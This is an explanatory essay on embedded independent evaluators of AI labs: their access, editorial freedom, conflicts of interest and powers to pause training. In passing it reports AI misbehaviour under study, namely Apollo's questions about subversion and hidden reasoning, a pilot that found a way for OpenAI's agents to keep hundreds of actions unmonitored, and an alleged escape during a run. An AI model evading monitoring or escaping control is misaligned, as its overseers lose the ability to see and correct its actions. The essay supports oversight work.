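| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whatever internal resources the work needs | Findings, after redactions |
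| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear in models during training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a test of the company's monitoring.

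The evaluators depend on the companies to different degrees. Anthropic pays Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free AI processing, some of which it uses for its own research.

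Apollo's six-person team will stay at OpenAI for four months. No law requires either company to let these evaluators in, so both can decline to renew the arrangements.

METR's position at Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, meaning risks from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic withholds the architecture, or design, of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share such details when they are important enough.

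To prevent leaks of Anthropic's secrets, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material. This removes one benefit of having METR at two companies, because the team at Anthropic cannot freely compare what it sees with what colleagues see at OpenAI. Nuclear inspectors can make such comparisons because they regularly visit other sites.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

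Access at OpenAI is narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI had signed voluntarily, and approved of its choice of evaluators. But he concluded that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI had presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noted that it had not mentioned the promise.

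Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets its team four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

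OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging service. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

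An approved list is most likely to silence employees who have bad news to report. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list knows that someone switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend. She cannot discuss it properly with Apollo without OpenAI learning that she approached them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, so she may well keep quiet.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful, because its staff know valuable secrets. It could protect most of those secrets by checking what evaluators publish, while letting evaluators interview anyone in private. On October 14, METR proposed private staff interviews to developers, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access.

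### Control over what evaluators publish

In September, Amodei and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial freedom. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its story, carried by The Indian Express, relied on two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

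The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A secret design can also be evidence of how dangerous a model is, so the parties may disagree about what a company can fairly redact.

Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only for new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

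In a pilot between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, though they expected more openness in future.

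Apollo has better terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

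Suppose the engineer in the example is on the approved list after all and tells Apollo about the monitoring tool, but no surviving log proves her account. If OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions about monitoring. Readers would know something was missing, but could not tell whether it was a trivial detail or a weekend without monitoring.

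METR has more freedom at Anthropic, which can redact only narrow categories that it fixed in advance. METR can publicly object if it thinks a redaction goes too far, but it cannot reveal the redacted text, so readers cannot judge who is right.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter six days after Amodei's proposal, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October. Its minimum conditions are:

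- Evaluators should have full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should have direct access to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
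- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest. It still falls short on access, because the letter exempts customer and other third-party data but not model architecture. Apollo's list of approved staff conflicts with the condition on private conversations, and Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports conflicts with editorial control.

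The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which evaluators can use to show how independent an assessment was. Under AEF-1, the company must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. METR used the standard for its review of four companies in May 2026.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious loopholes. Its checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company at the same time, which misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but disclosure does not remove an evaluator's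 reason to please a future employer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so one of OpenAI's rivals may own part of a company that is examining OpenAI's models. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose such a stake but could still do the work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

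### Funding, friendships and future access

Bak-Coleman also objects to how evaluators get their money and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and people move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust an environmental inspector funded this way by oil investors. METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks many of these organisations would struggle to pass it.

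The companies and evaluators have partial answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious source of pressure. Excluding everyone with past ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Evaluators could instead agree by contract to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, as many senior bank examiners must.

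A waiting period would not stop evaluators from worrying about losing access. METR and Redwood acknowledged this pressure in the Hugging Face inquiry. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Gujarat's pollution auditors wrote lenient reports to keep their clients, and an unpaid evaluator can have a similar motive to be lenient in order to keep its access.

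METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the small sample and the wording of a survey on how people used Anthropic's model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, which is encouraging.

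But METR was criticising an argument for low risk, and a company can accept that criticism more easily than a finding of high risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* later summarised METR as questioning the risk report's methods while affirming that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that publicly said an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use.

The first results suggest that outsiders with deep access find faults the company has missed. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood discovered a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Apollo had not said when its four months would begin, so it is unlikely to finish its reports before March 2027.

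### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic reports that it admits the comparison is imperfect. A big bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, and so does an AI company. The two kinds of overseer differ in other ways:

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
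|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law lets the regulator examine the bank | Anthropic's permission |
| Choice of overseer | The law decides which regulator examines the bank | Anthropic chose METR |
| Pay | The regulator, in some cases from compulsory fees on banks | METR, without payment from Anthropic |
| Tenure | The bank cannot send them away | Anthropic can decline to continue |
| Power to compel | Can demand records, and the regulator can issue orders and fines | Can ask for information and describe limits on its access |
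| Publication | Findings are almost always confidential | Findings are public, with redactions |

METR has the advantage in publication. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it promised to describe the scope and limits of its work openly.

METR's lack of legal power will matter most when relations with Anthropic are bad. A regulator can compel a bank to hand over a document, but if Anthropic refuses to hand one over, METR can only make the refusal public. Anthropic can then choose bad publicity over disclosure, and will probably be most willing to do so when the document is most damaging.

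There are also few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He still thought the arrangement was better than nothing, and wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities. If six people did nothing but read agent records, at ten minutes each, they could read about 24,000 in four months.

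More people and legal authority would help, but they would not guarantee good oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both and still did not get the bank to fix its weaknesses before it collapsed.

### Observing, advising and stopping work

Suppose that halfway through a training run, an evaluator notices that the company's monitoring tool does not cover a new type of agent. She could report the gap, help engineers close it, or order them to stop the run until they close it.

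If she only reports the gap, she can judge the company freely, because she had no part in designing the tool or responding to the fault. But the agents will remain unmonitored until someone at the company acts, and she may have to watch a harm she could have prevented. A right to take urgent findings straight to the board, as the Forum's letter recommends, would give her more influence without making her responsible for the solution.

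If an evaluator helps to design a fix, the engineers might close the gap that afternoon. But if the fix later fails, she will have to judge her own idea, just as a police board that helps to plan an operation later has to review its own plan. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closest to this role, because Goodfire's researchers help to find and correct faults in training. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That work may make models safer, but OpenAI should not present it as independent oversight.

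An evaluator can limit self-review by describing the fault and leaving engineers to choose the remedy. Someone still has to check that the remedy works. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

The power to stop a run would give the evaluator the most influence. An evaluator with that power in September might have acted sooner than OpenAI's staff, who allegedly let a run continue for two hours after detecting an escape.

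But this power would also reduce her independence the most. An evaluator who lets a run continue has in effect approved it, and will have a reason to defend that decision if something goes wrong. The company could tell the public that independent experts had cleared the run. A critical report may embarrass the company, but a halt that costs $10 million a day would give its managers a stronger reason to charm, mislead or replace her. And a handful of people from a private organisation would be making these decisions without answering to the company's shareholders or the public.

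The company could avoid much of this by letting evaluators pause a run for up to 24 hours. Within that time, a named executive would have to decide in writing whether to resume it. The executive would remain responsible for the decision, as a chief constable does under Patten's idea of operational responsibility, so the evaluator could later judge it fairly.

Some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. If evaluators called six a year, the pauses would cost the company $60 million at $10 million each. That would be worth paying if together they removed a 10% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. A public authority, which answers to courts and voters, should decide on any longer halt.

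### Auditing the embedded evaluators

Even evaluators who only observe can gradually adopt the company's view of what is normal. A separate outside auditor could look for signs of this if the embedded team logged every concern as it arose, including those it later dropped.

Suppose the embedded team logs 200 concerns in a year, reports 40 and drops 160, of which 16 are serious. If auditors re-examine 30 randomly chosen dropped concerns, they have about a 97% chance of picking at least one serious one. However, they may not recognise it as serious, and re-examining dropped concerns cannot reveal any that the team never logged. Auditors should therefore also interview staff who have had no contact with the team.

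The same auditors could settle disputes over redactions. If METR objected to a redaction, the auditors could read the missing passage under a duty of confidentiality and state publicly whether it fell within the agreed categories. This would tell readers which side was right without revealing Anthropic's secrets.

This check would be weak if the company chose the auditor, as Illinois will allow for its yearly audits from 2028. A regulator could instead pick the auditor at random from a register like the one California is creating, and developers could pay the fees through a common fund. The register would also need members from outside the small group of organisations that now evaluate frontier AI, because auditors may hesitate to criticise people they have worked with or hope to work for. A member of METR's board, for example, used to advise Transluce. Accounting firms and government institutes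 should therefore be on the register once they have learned enough about AI.
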